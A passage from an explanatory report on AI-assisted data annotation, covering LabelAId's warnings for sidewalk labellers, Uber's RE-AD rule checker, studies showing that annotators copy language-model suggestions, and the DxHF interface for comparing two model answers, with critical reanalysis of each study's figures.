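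When the program infers a mistake, a window opens with a tip, such as "Do not label driveways as curb ramps", and buttons to keep the label, remove it or view common mistakes. The third button shows the volunteer's label beside pictures of typical errors, and another click brings up correct examples. The window can't identify the specific mistake, because the program estimates only whether a label is probably wrong.

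### Fewer wrong labels, but no count of missed ones

To test the warnings, Li and colleagues recruited 34 people who had never used Project Sidewalk and showed warnings to half of them. Both groups completed the same short tutorial and labelled the same eight routes, and researchers then checked every label.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1,347 | 1,318 |
| Wrong labels | 744 | 165 |
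| Share of labels that were correct | 64% | 89% |
| Wrong curb ramp labels | 487 | 23 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 47 minutes |

Li and colleagues report that warnings raised precision, the share of labels that were correct, by 19.2%. The table shows a larger difference, probably because it pools all the labels, which gives more weight to people who placed many.

Precision doesn't count features that people failed to mark, and the researchers did not measure these omissions. Both groups covered the same routes, so the number of correct labels can serve as a rough measure. It was only 2% lower with warnings, so there is no sign that the warnings caused people to miss many more features overall. However, correct labels for missing sidewalks fell from 94 to 72, and both groups may have missed many of the same features, which this comparison would not show. LabelAId can't reduce such omissions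 because it reacts only to labels that someone has placed.

The researchers conclude that the warnings did not slow people down, because the difference in time was not statistically significant. But times varied so much within each group that the warnings could plausibly have done anything from saving 11 minutes to adding 28.

The warnings appeared only 172 times, but the group that received them placed 579 fewer wrong labels, so correcting individual labels can't explain most of the difference. Curb ramps account for four fifths of it. Participants may have learned from one or two warnings to stop marking driveways as curb ramps, and one said that the page of common mistakes "totally shifted my perspective". If so, a clearer sentence about driveways in the tutorial might have worked nearly as well.

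Other explanations are possible. Eight of the 17 people who received warnings felt that an AI was observing them, and Li and colleagues suspect that this made them more careful. The groups were also so small that a few people who marked hundreds of driveways could account for much of the gap. Both groups improved by about the same amount on a quiz given before and after the session, so there is no evidence from the quiz that the warnings taught people more.

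### The cost of false warnings

LabelAId's warnings were right 88% of the time for curb ramps, but only 36% of the time for obstacles and 38% for damaged surfaces. The paper's discussion mistakenly calls the 36% and 38% false-positive rates. Participants rejected 83% of the obstacle warnings and 73% of the surface warnings, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that people trusted their own judgement over the software.

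The same figures show that participants also rejected correct warnings. False warnings made up 64% of the obstacle warnings, but participants rejected more than that, so even if they rejected every false warning, they must have rejected some correct ones too. By this calculation, they rejected more than half of the correct warnings about obstacles and more than a quarter of those about surfaces. Fewer, more accurate warnings might therefore have caught more errors.

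### RE-AD checks one rule at a time

LabelAId's rules apply only to sidewalks. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system at Uber, which sells data labelling to other companies. The system checks annotators' work against each client's written guidelines. In the paper's example, annotators write conversations, so the rules concern their text.

A language model first splits the guidelines into single rules. A second step checks that each rule contains only one requirement and doesn't overlap with another, and splits or merges rules that fail. Annotators won't get a warning about a rule the model overlooks, so managers can add rules by hand, according to Uber's *Requirement Adherence*, a description of the system on the company's engineering blog. The labelling tool also suggests how to fix each problem it finds.

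The system then sorts the rules by difficulty. Ordinary program code checks format rules, a fast language model checks simple ones, and a more capable model checks subjective ones, writing a short rationale before it decides. In this table, precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of rule violations that the system found:

| Type of rule | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
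|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Each message has 20 to 150 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple | The first message includes a greeting | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Subjective | The tone is professional | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The checks run at the same time and typically take 2.3 seconds. Asking the more capable model to check every rule in one request took 37 seconds. The single request scored higher on subjective rules (F1 of 0.61) but lower on format rules (0.76), since language models often miscount words and turns. Malreddy and colleagues suggest that splitting the guidelines may remove context that subjective rules need.

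A precision of 0.40 means that six in ten warnings about subjective rules were false. Warnings would become even less reliable as annotators improved. If annotators broke these rules 100 times, the system would catch about 88 violations and raise about 130 false warnings. If they broke the rules only 50 times in the same amount of work, it would still raise about 130 false warnings, and only a quarter of its warnings would be right.

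These figures come from an artificial test. Language models wrote a set of 20 rules and the conversations, and inserted exactly one violation into each conversation. A language model also verified the answers for the simple and subjective rules. Malreddy and colleagues point out that some of the "false" warnings may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague rule. Real annotators may also make several mistakes at once, or mistakes that a model wouldn't insert.

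### Why accepted warnings don't prove that labels improved

During a month of live use, annotators accepted 82% of RE-AD's warnings and changed their work. Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false warnings. This count relies on the annotators' judgment of each warning, although the system exists because annotators make mistakes. An annotator warned that a message sounds unprofessional may rewrite it because that is quicker than working out whether the warning is justified.

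Annotators may have accepted some false warnings during live use. In the artificial test, at most 67% of warnings were correct at any of the three simulated skill levels. If the live warnings were no more accurate, annotators accepted at least 15 false warnings for every 100 shown. The live warnings may have been more accurate, for example if most concerned format, but the paper doesn't break them down by type.

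The acceptance rate also leaves out violations the system missed and any new mistakes annotators made while rewriting. The study had no comparison group without warnings. Uber changed the labelling interface during the same period, and the annotators were gaining experience. Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that both may have affected the result.

Uber also says that the system reduced the number of required audits by 80%, but doesn't explain how it measured this. A company might audit less because it trusts its automatic checks, even if the data hasn't improved. A better test would be to turn on the warnings for a random half of the annotators, then have experts check everyone's finished work without knowing who received the warnings.

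RE-AD lets annotators ignore its warnings. This matters for subjective rules, because a system that blocked submission until the warning disappeared would make annotators change correct work.

### How suggestions pull labels towards the model's

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested what happens when annotators see a language model's labels before choosing their own. It involved 410 crowd workers, who had to spend three minutes on the guidelines page. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced the speaker's decision. Five people labelled each quote under each condition.

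| What annotators saw | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.3 |
| GPT-4's labels in a list below the quote | 78.0 |
| The same list, described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options | 66.2 |

Suggestions did not make people faster. The groups that received suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra time these groups took.

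Annotators chose far more of GPT-4's labels when they saw them as suggestions. Without suggestions, an average of 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed for a quote were chosen by at least three of the five annotators. With suggestions, the average rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

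Majority voting cancels out independent mistakes, but it can amplify the effect of suggestions that all annotators see. If each of five annotators independently had a 45% chance of choosing a proposed label, a majority would choose it 41% of the time. If suggestions raised each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority would choose it 84% of the time.

The shift could change the conclusions of a study that used these labels. Unassisted annotators found four quotes in which people said they had based their decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's labels listed below the quotes found 19. Annotators who saw suggestions also said they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

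### How copied labels inflate a model's score

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. Suppose a model labels 100 messages, and annotators who haven't seen its labels would disagree with 20 of them, giving a measured accuracy of 80%. If the annotators see the model's labels first and accept 15 of those 20, its measured accuracy rises to 95%, even though the model hasn't changed.

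*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that annotators' labels agreed more closely with a model's when the annotators had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. When Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Using a different model's suggestions may only partly solve this. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either model's agreed with those of unassisted people, so annotators who copied one model's labels would probably also raise the other model's score.

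The experiment can't show whether the assisted or unassisted labels were better. The task was subjective, unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded annotators of labels they had overlooked. Even if the assisted labels were more accurate on the whole, they would be a poor test of GPT-4, because any of its mistakes that annotators copied would count as correct answers.

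### Which wrong suggestions people accept

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen said that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted several kinds of error:

| Planted error | Share that participants caught |
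|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

People missed most of the errors that required applying the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Human review may therefore be weakest where a model has misread the guidelines. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the definitions may have been hard to apply whether or not an AI suggested a figure.

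The design of the screen also affected how often people rejected a figure. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value when they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). If the main aim is to catch errors, rejecting a suggestion should be as easy as accepting it, and someone else could supply the correction.

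People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and it did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already trying hard. If so, telling them to be careful is unlikely to help much.

### When suggestions save work

Suggestions save the most time when finding the right label is a large part of the job. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 doctors and senior medical students match terms in medical notes to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. When an annotator highlighted a term, software offered ten possible labels, which cut the median time per term from 6 seconds to 3. Annotators found and correctly labelled 80% of the terms in the answer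 key with suggestions and 76% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the New York experiment, all 20 labels were already on the screen, so annotators had little searching to do.

When the list lacked the right label because the term was difficult, the clinicians searched the full vocabulary more than 80% of the time. But the researchers also removed the right label from some lists that would normally have included it. The clinicians then searched less often (73%) and got only 53% of these terms right, compared with 76% for those who had either the full list or no list. Some chose a related but wrong label, such as "ultrasonography" instead of "echocardiogram" for the term "echo".

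In a second stage, the software highlighted terms and labelled them in advance. The clinicians corrected wrong labels but were slower to reject terms it should not have highlighted. They also added fewer terms of their own, while believing they had been thorough. Levy and colleagues therefore found that even experts risk missing terms. An annotator who sees many highlighted terms on a page can easily assume that the rest needs no attention.

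Other studies are more favourable. In the Czech treebank study described earlier, Mikulová and colleagues found that suggested labels saved time without reducing accuracy. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students who received suggestions agreed with each other more, were more accurate, and corrected many of the wrong suggestions.

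*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that experts worked faster with suggestions, and concluded that the suggestions introduced negligible bias. That conclusion was based partly on comparing how often each label appeared with and without suggestions. These frequencies can stay the same even when annotators copy incorrect suggestions, because a label wrongly applied to some items may be wrongly left off others.

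These results are compatible with the harmful ones, because the overall effect depends on how often the software is right. Suppose annotators label 85% of messages correctly by themselves. A correct suggestion raises this to 93%, and a wrong one lowers it to 45%:

| Share of suggestions that are right | Annotators' accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 45% = 88.2% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 45% = 83.4% |

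In the first case, accuracy rises by 3 points, but on a yes/no question, nearly half of the remaining errors match the software's mistakes, compared with a tenth of errors when annotators work alone. Systematic errors like these do more harm in training than scattered ones.

One way to limit the damage from wrong suggestions is to show annotators where the software is unsure. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, a trial in which 120 people reviewed boxes around objects in driving scenes, found that this reduced the average time per image from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds. Accuracy also improved, but the gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the software's original boxes.

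### Showing suggestions only after a first judgement

Projects can also hide the software's label until the annotator has recorded their own. The language-learning company Duolingo does this when annotators decide what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether they are an adult or a vegetarian. The purpose is to keep the annotator's first label independent while still allowing it to be compared with the model's (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026, *WhoSaidIt*).

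The comparison is useful because people often overlook labels. Gao and colleagues checked Duolingo's original human labels against revised ones in 11 languages. The labels annotators had given were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But annotators had often missed about half of the sentences that should have had a given label. In several cases, a language model caught a label they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

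These figures probably exaggerate how much people miss. The researchers chose about two sentences where the model and the original labels disagreed for every one where they agreed. They had revised the guidelines too, so some of the apparent omissions may have been correct under the old rules. The model also made mistakes, sometimes labelling the speaker a parent because the sentence mentioned someone else's "mom".

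Delayed display loses most of the time that suggestions can save, because the annotator has to do the full task first. It suits test sets and difficult items better than large volumes of routine work. Projects should store the annotator's answers from both before and after the suggestion appears. They can use the first answer to measure agreement between annotators and to test the model, since the model has not influenced it. The second can go into the training data if gold items show that annotators' changes usually improve the labels.

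Gao and colleagues described this practice but did not compare it with showing suggestions immediately. People might still abandon a correct first answer when they learn that the model disagrees. They might also stick to a wrong one, as LabelAId's users seem to have done when they rejected correct warnings about obstacles. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to see suggestions immediately, after their first answer or not at all. They should report accuracy separately for items with right and wrong suggestions, because an average could hide mistakes that annotators copied from the model.

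A project can use a model without influencing its annotators by hiding the model's labels from them. It can then count the model as one more annotator when it combines the labels, as the researchers did with GPT-4 in the study of scientific abstracts.

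## Interfaces for comparing two answers from a language model

Most projects that collect preference labels show two answers side by side and leave the annotator to find the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that breaks both answers into short claims and links the similar ones. In a study with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The study used only ten pairs of answers and measured accuracy against labels that also contain errors.

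### Why long answers are hard to compare

An annotator has to read both answers, remember the first while reading the second, and match the passages about the same point. Suppose a customer asks a software company's chatbot how to recover deleted photos. If one answer gives a 30-day limit in its first paragraph and the other gives a 90-day limit in its last, the annotator may miss the conflict. An annotator who notices it still has to know which limit is right.

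De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied how people read pairs of answers by blurring the text so that annotators had to reveal it with the mouse. The study had 300 participants, and three of them compared each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. In 54% of comparisons they reread some of the text, most often in the answer they then chose.

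The participants agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25), but skipping text doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. People who agreed had read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed (58% and 57%). People who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often, perhaps because the pairs they reread were harder to judge.

These answers averaged under 150 words, and de Langis and colleagues had left out the longest tenth of the pairs. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which had people compare answers from coding assistants, also left out very long ones. Such studies may therefore understate the difficulty of the comparisons that developers now need.

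Experts disagree about long research reports too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa about 0.41). In pilot work for *DeepFact* (2026), annotators checking claims in long reports started out focused but did worse as the work went on. Second annotators who knew the subject less well often deferred to the first, which can inflate agreement.

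Annotators who can't easily compare the content of two answers may go by length instead. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. When comparing two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but those documents were also usually longer. The researchers then rewrote the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked lawyers to judge again. From the results, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this may be sound judgement, since a thorough legal analysis often needs more words.

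### Side-by-side, rating and ranking screens

According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), an overview of six feedback interfaces, the screen used to collect the HH-RLHF data shows annotators two texts and has them choose the better one. The screen does not help them find the differences.

The five-point scale described earlier can help identify unreliable choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of the other 46. The researchers used only the "much better" choices to test models.

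For InstructGPT, annotators used one page to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and another to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ranking collects comparisons quickly, but one mistake can reverse several of them. An annotator who misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last reverses 8 of the 36 pairs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after OpenAI had screened them.

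### How DxHF rearranges two answers

DxHF prepares a pair of answers in three steps:

1. **Splitting.** Software divides each answer into sentences, and the language model GPT-4o splits each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. Its instructions encourage it to keep the original words.
2. **Fading.** Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey.
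3. **Linking.** The software compares the meanings of claims across the two answers and draws a line between similar ones. GPT-4o gives each link a keyword.

Annotators first see the ordinary screen. If they click "decompose", the full answers move to the sides and the claims appear between them. Pointing at a claim or keyword highlights the linked claims and the passages they came from. Annotators can also sort the claims by relevance.

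For the question about deleted photos, answer A might be "I'm sorry about your photos. Open the Trash folder and choose Restore. Photos stay there for 30 days." Answer B might be "Deleted photos stay in the Trash folder for 90 days, and you can restore them from there. Our new albums keep photos organised." DxHF could show them like this:

| Claims in answer A | Link | Claims in answer B |
|---|---|---|
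| I'm sorry about your photos (pale) | | |
| Open the Trash folder | | |
| Choose Restore | Restoring | You can restore them from there |
| Photos stay there for 30 days | Time limit | Deleted photos stay in the Trash folder for 90 days |
| | | Our new albums keep photos organised (pale) |

The "time limit" link makes the conflict easy to notice, but the annotator still has to find out which limit is right. The shading doesn't help with that, because a false claim can be as relevant as a true one.

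### A simulation that may favour splitting

Shi and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators with 50 pairs from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o score the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, either as a whole or claim by claim. They then calculated the probability of each choice with the formula that links a reward model's scores to choices, multiplying the difference in scores by a number, β. A higher β makes the simulated annotator more likely to pick the answer with the higher score, and at β = 0 the choice is random. Splitting combined with fading and linking was the most accurate method throughout, and splitting alone was more accurate than scoring whole answers when β was below 2.

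This advantage may come partly from how the scores are combined. Shi and colleagues describe the score of a split answer as an average, but their formula adds up the scores of its claims. If two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.7 and β = 2, the simulated annotator picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer is instead split into five claims that each have the whole answer's score, the totals are 4.0 and 3.5, and the annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time. Splitting would then appear to help unreliable annotators without giving them any new information. Adding the scores also favours answers with more claims.

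### The study with 160 people

In the main study, each participant compared five pairs of answers on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF, choosing the more helpful answer in each pair. This produced 800 choices for each interface. A choice counted as correct if it matched the HH-RLHF label.

| | Ordinary screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Wrong choices | 38.4% | 33.7% |

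The difference is 4.7 percentage points, which the abstract calls a 5% improvement. In relative terms, correct choices rose by 7.6% and wrong choices fell by about an eighth. Among participants who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4%, which also appears to mean percentage points.

The larger gain among unsure participants is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues calculated it after excluding people who rated their certainty 5, the maximum, which left 138 people. Participants gave these ratings while using the two screens, and DxHF may have changed how sure they felt. The uncertain choices on the two screens may therefore differ in how easy the pairs were or in who made them.

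DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison, but this could still be a good use of time. If three people using the ordinary screen were each right 61.6% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 67% of the time, about the same as one person using DxHF. Having two more people read the answers would probably add more than 18 seconds, since the study excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds on a comparison.

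A more serious problem is that the study used only ten pairs of answers. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the test accounts only for chance differences between people, not between pairs of answers. If DxHF had raised accuracy by 47 points on one pair and made no difference on the other nine, the average gain would also have been 4.7 points. A study with 100 pairs and fewer judgements of each would better show how DxHF performs on new material.

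The researchers also removed some of the pairs that DxHF might help with most. They left out questions that required specialist knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects. They also left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the study can't show whether DxHF makes people less likely to favour the longer answer.

### Removing one feature at a time

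In a third study, 36 people used the full version of DxHF, a version without links and a version without shading. Each person compared three pairs with each version, which makes 108 choices per version:

| Version | Correct choices | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 72 (66.7%) | 4.31 |
| Without links | 71 (65.7%) | 3.94 |
| Without shading | 68 (63.0%) | 3.81 |

The ratings differed significantly, but the accuracy figures differed by only one and four choices, which isn't reliable evidence that either feature makes people more accurate. The study also didn't include an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether splitting alone helps.

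### How errors in the yardstick shrink a gain

Random errors in the HH-RLHF labels make an improvement in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose a new interface raises people's true accuracy from 80% to 90% on each of ten pairs, but two of the ten labels are wrong. On the eight pairs with correct labels, measured accuracy also rises from 80% to 90%. On the other two, every right choice counts as a mistake, so measured accuracy falls from 20% to 10%. Average measured accuracy therefore rises from 68% to 74%, a gain of 6 points instead of the true 10.

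If e is the share of recorded labels that are wrong, then:

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

If 20% of the labels were wrong, DxHF's measured gain of 4.7 points would correspond to a true gain of 7.8 points. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so this correction doesn't make the estimate more certain.

Nobody knows how many of the ten labels were wrong. De Langis and colleagues' annotators matched the original HH-RLHF choices 59% of the time, close to the 61.6% agreement on Shi and colleagues' ordinary screen. If the old and new annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors, each group would be right about 71% of the time, since 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59. With 29% of the labels wrong, DxHF's true gain would be about 11 points. But some of these disagreements are probably differences of opinion, in which case neither choice is an error.

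Other estimates come from models. Pan and colleagues' figure of 39% is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier. Xu and colleagues found that the predictions of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's human labels contradicted 25% of those labels. They reversed the contradicted labels and used the altered set as the standard in their RLTHF experiments, so the agreement rates given earlier for RLTHF measure agreement with the altered labels. Training on the altered labels worked better than training on the originals, which suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced.

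Shared biases can distort the result in either direction. If the original annotators wrongly preferred the more confident answer in three of the ten pairs, a screen that helped people discount confidence would score worse on those three, while one that made confident answers look even better would score higher and produce worse labels. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, because they would all be scored against the same ten labels. A better test would use pairs whose correct answer is known independently of the annotators, for example because experts had checked the facts or the researchers had planted an error in one answer.

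### What splitting can lose

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change its meaning, even when each claim is faithful to the original. In an example from the DxHF paper, a sentence saying that a man "has written and directed two short films" is split into two claims, that he has written two short films and that he has directed two short films. A reader can no longer tell whether there are two films or four.

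Shi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes adds or changes words, but say this doesn't significantly affect the comparison. They don't report how often it happens or how often a claim goes missing. Everyone who compares the pair would see the same error. Fading has a similar risk. If an answer's warning not to empty the Trash folder got a low relevance score, the customer's most important sentence would be faded and annotators could easily miss it.

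The full text stays available, but annotators may not go back to it. One participant warned that DxHF users might not read the text as a whole and could miss its overall impression.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF isn't well suited to judging coherence, tone or style. A list of claims can't show that an answer rambles or sounds patronising, and DxHF would probably fade an apology that a customer would appreciate. Judgements of the parts can also differ from judgements of the whole. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people judged two sets of comments on stories, one written by a person and the other by an AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both sets equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers suggest that the AI's comments may have seemed more coherent or better formatted.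 DxHF could help a project that wants labels for factual accuracy by reducing the influence of coherence, tone and formatting, but these qualities matter if the project wants to know which answer people would rather read.

### Scoring each answer before comparing

An interface can also make annotators examine both answers by having them score each one on set criteria before comparing them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such an interface at the Chinese platform RedNote. Annotators score each answer separately for qualities such as factual grounding, safety and format, and then rank the answers side by side. One group sees only the question and the answers, while a second group also sees an automatic judge's reasoning and sources. Senior experts settle cases where the groups' scores differ.

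This arrangement can reveal when the judge's reasoning has swayed people, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the screen with an ordinary one. The search model they trained with the resulting system did better in a live trial, though that trial doesn't show how much the screen contributed.

*JudgmentBench* tested criteria and comparisons separately. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents on a list of criteria written by legal experts or compared them in pairs:

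| | Scoring on criteria | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Comparing documents directly was faster than scoring them on criteria and recovered the intended order better, but much of its advantage was associated with length. Lawyers comparing documents picked the higher-quality one 16.9 percentage points more often than chance. Without 66% of that lead, they would pick it about 56% of the time, close to the result for criteria. Length may have influenced the criteria scores too, so this isn't a fair final comparison. The criteria also often failed to distinguish the documents, and about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

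The trial therefore doesn't show whether scoring first would improve a later comparison. Scoring first might make people read more carefully, or it might limit their attention to criteria that leave out what matters. The researchers suggest future work on using criteria to guide a comparison.

### Ratings, sliders and untested aids

Direct comparison also did better than ratings in a trial with paintings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. The experts averaged 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings on a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements. But comparisons can't show whether both paintings are good or both are bad, so Zhao and colleagues set the scale using ratings on which experts agreed. Looking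 over two paintings also takes far less time than reading two long texts.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, replaces the single choice with sliders. For each answer, annotators set how much they support it and how much they oppose it, and the screen shows the remainder as hesitation. Someone who gives 30% support and 20% opposition is 50% hesitant. Du reports average agreement of 0.79 with sliders and 0.67 with a simple choice, but these figures are hard to compare because the paper's formula for slider agreement halves the average distance between annotators, so it gives 0.5 even when two annotators completely disagree. Only five people used each method, and Du did not check their choices against known correct answers.

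Several simpler aids have not been tested in a trial. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests models on long videos, the screen underlines the differences between two answers and lets annotators turn the underlining off. The majority of annotators agreed with the intended answer in 147 of 152 pairs, but all of them had the underlining available. The 2023 survey mentions an earlier proposal to collect a separate preference for each written rule. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking a question about the end of each answer, which would at least show whether annotators had read that far.
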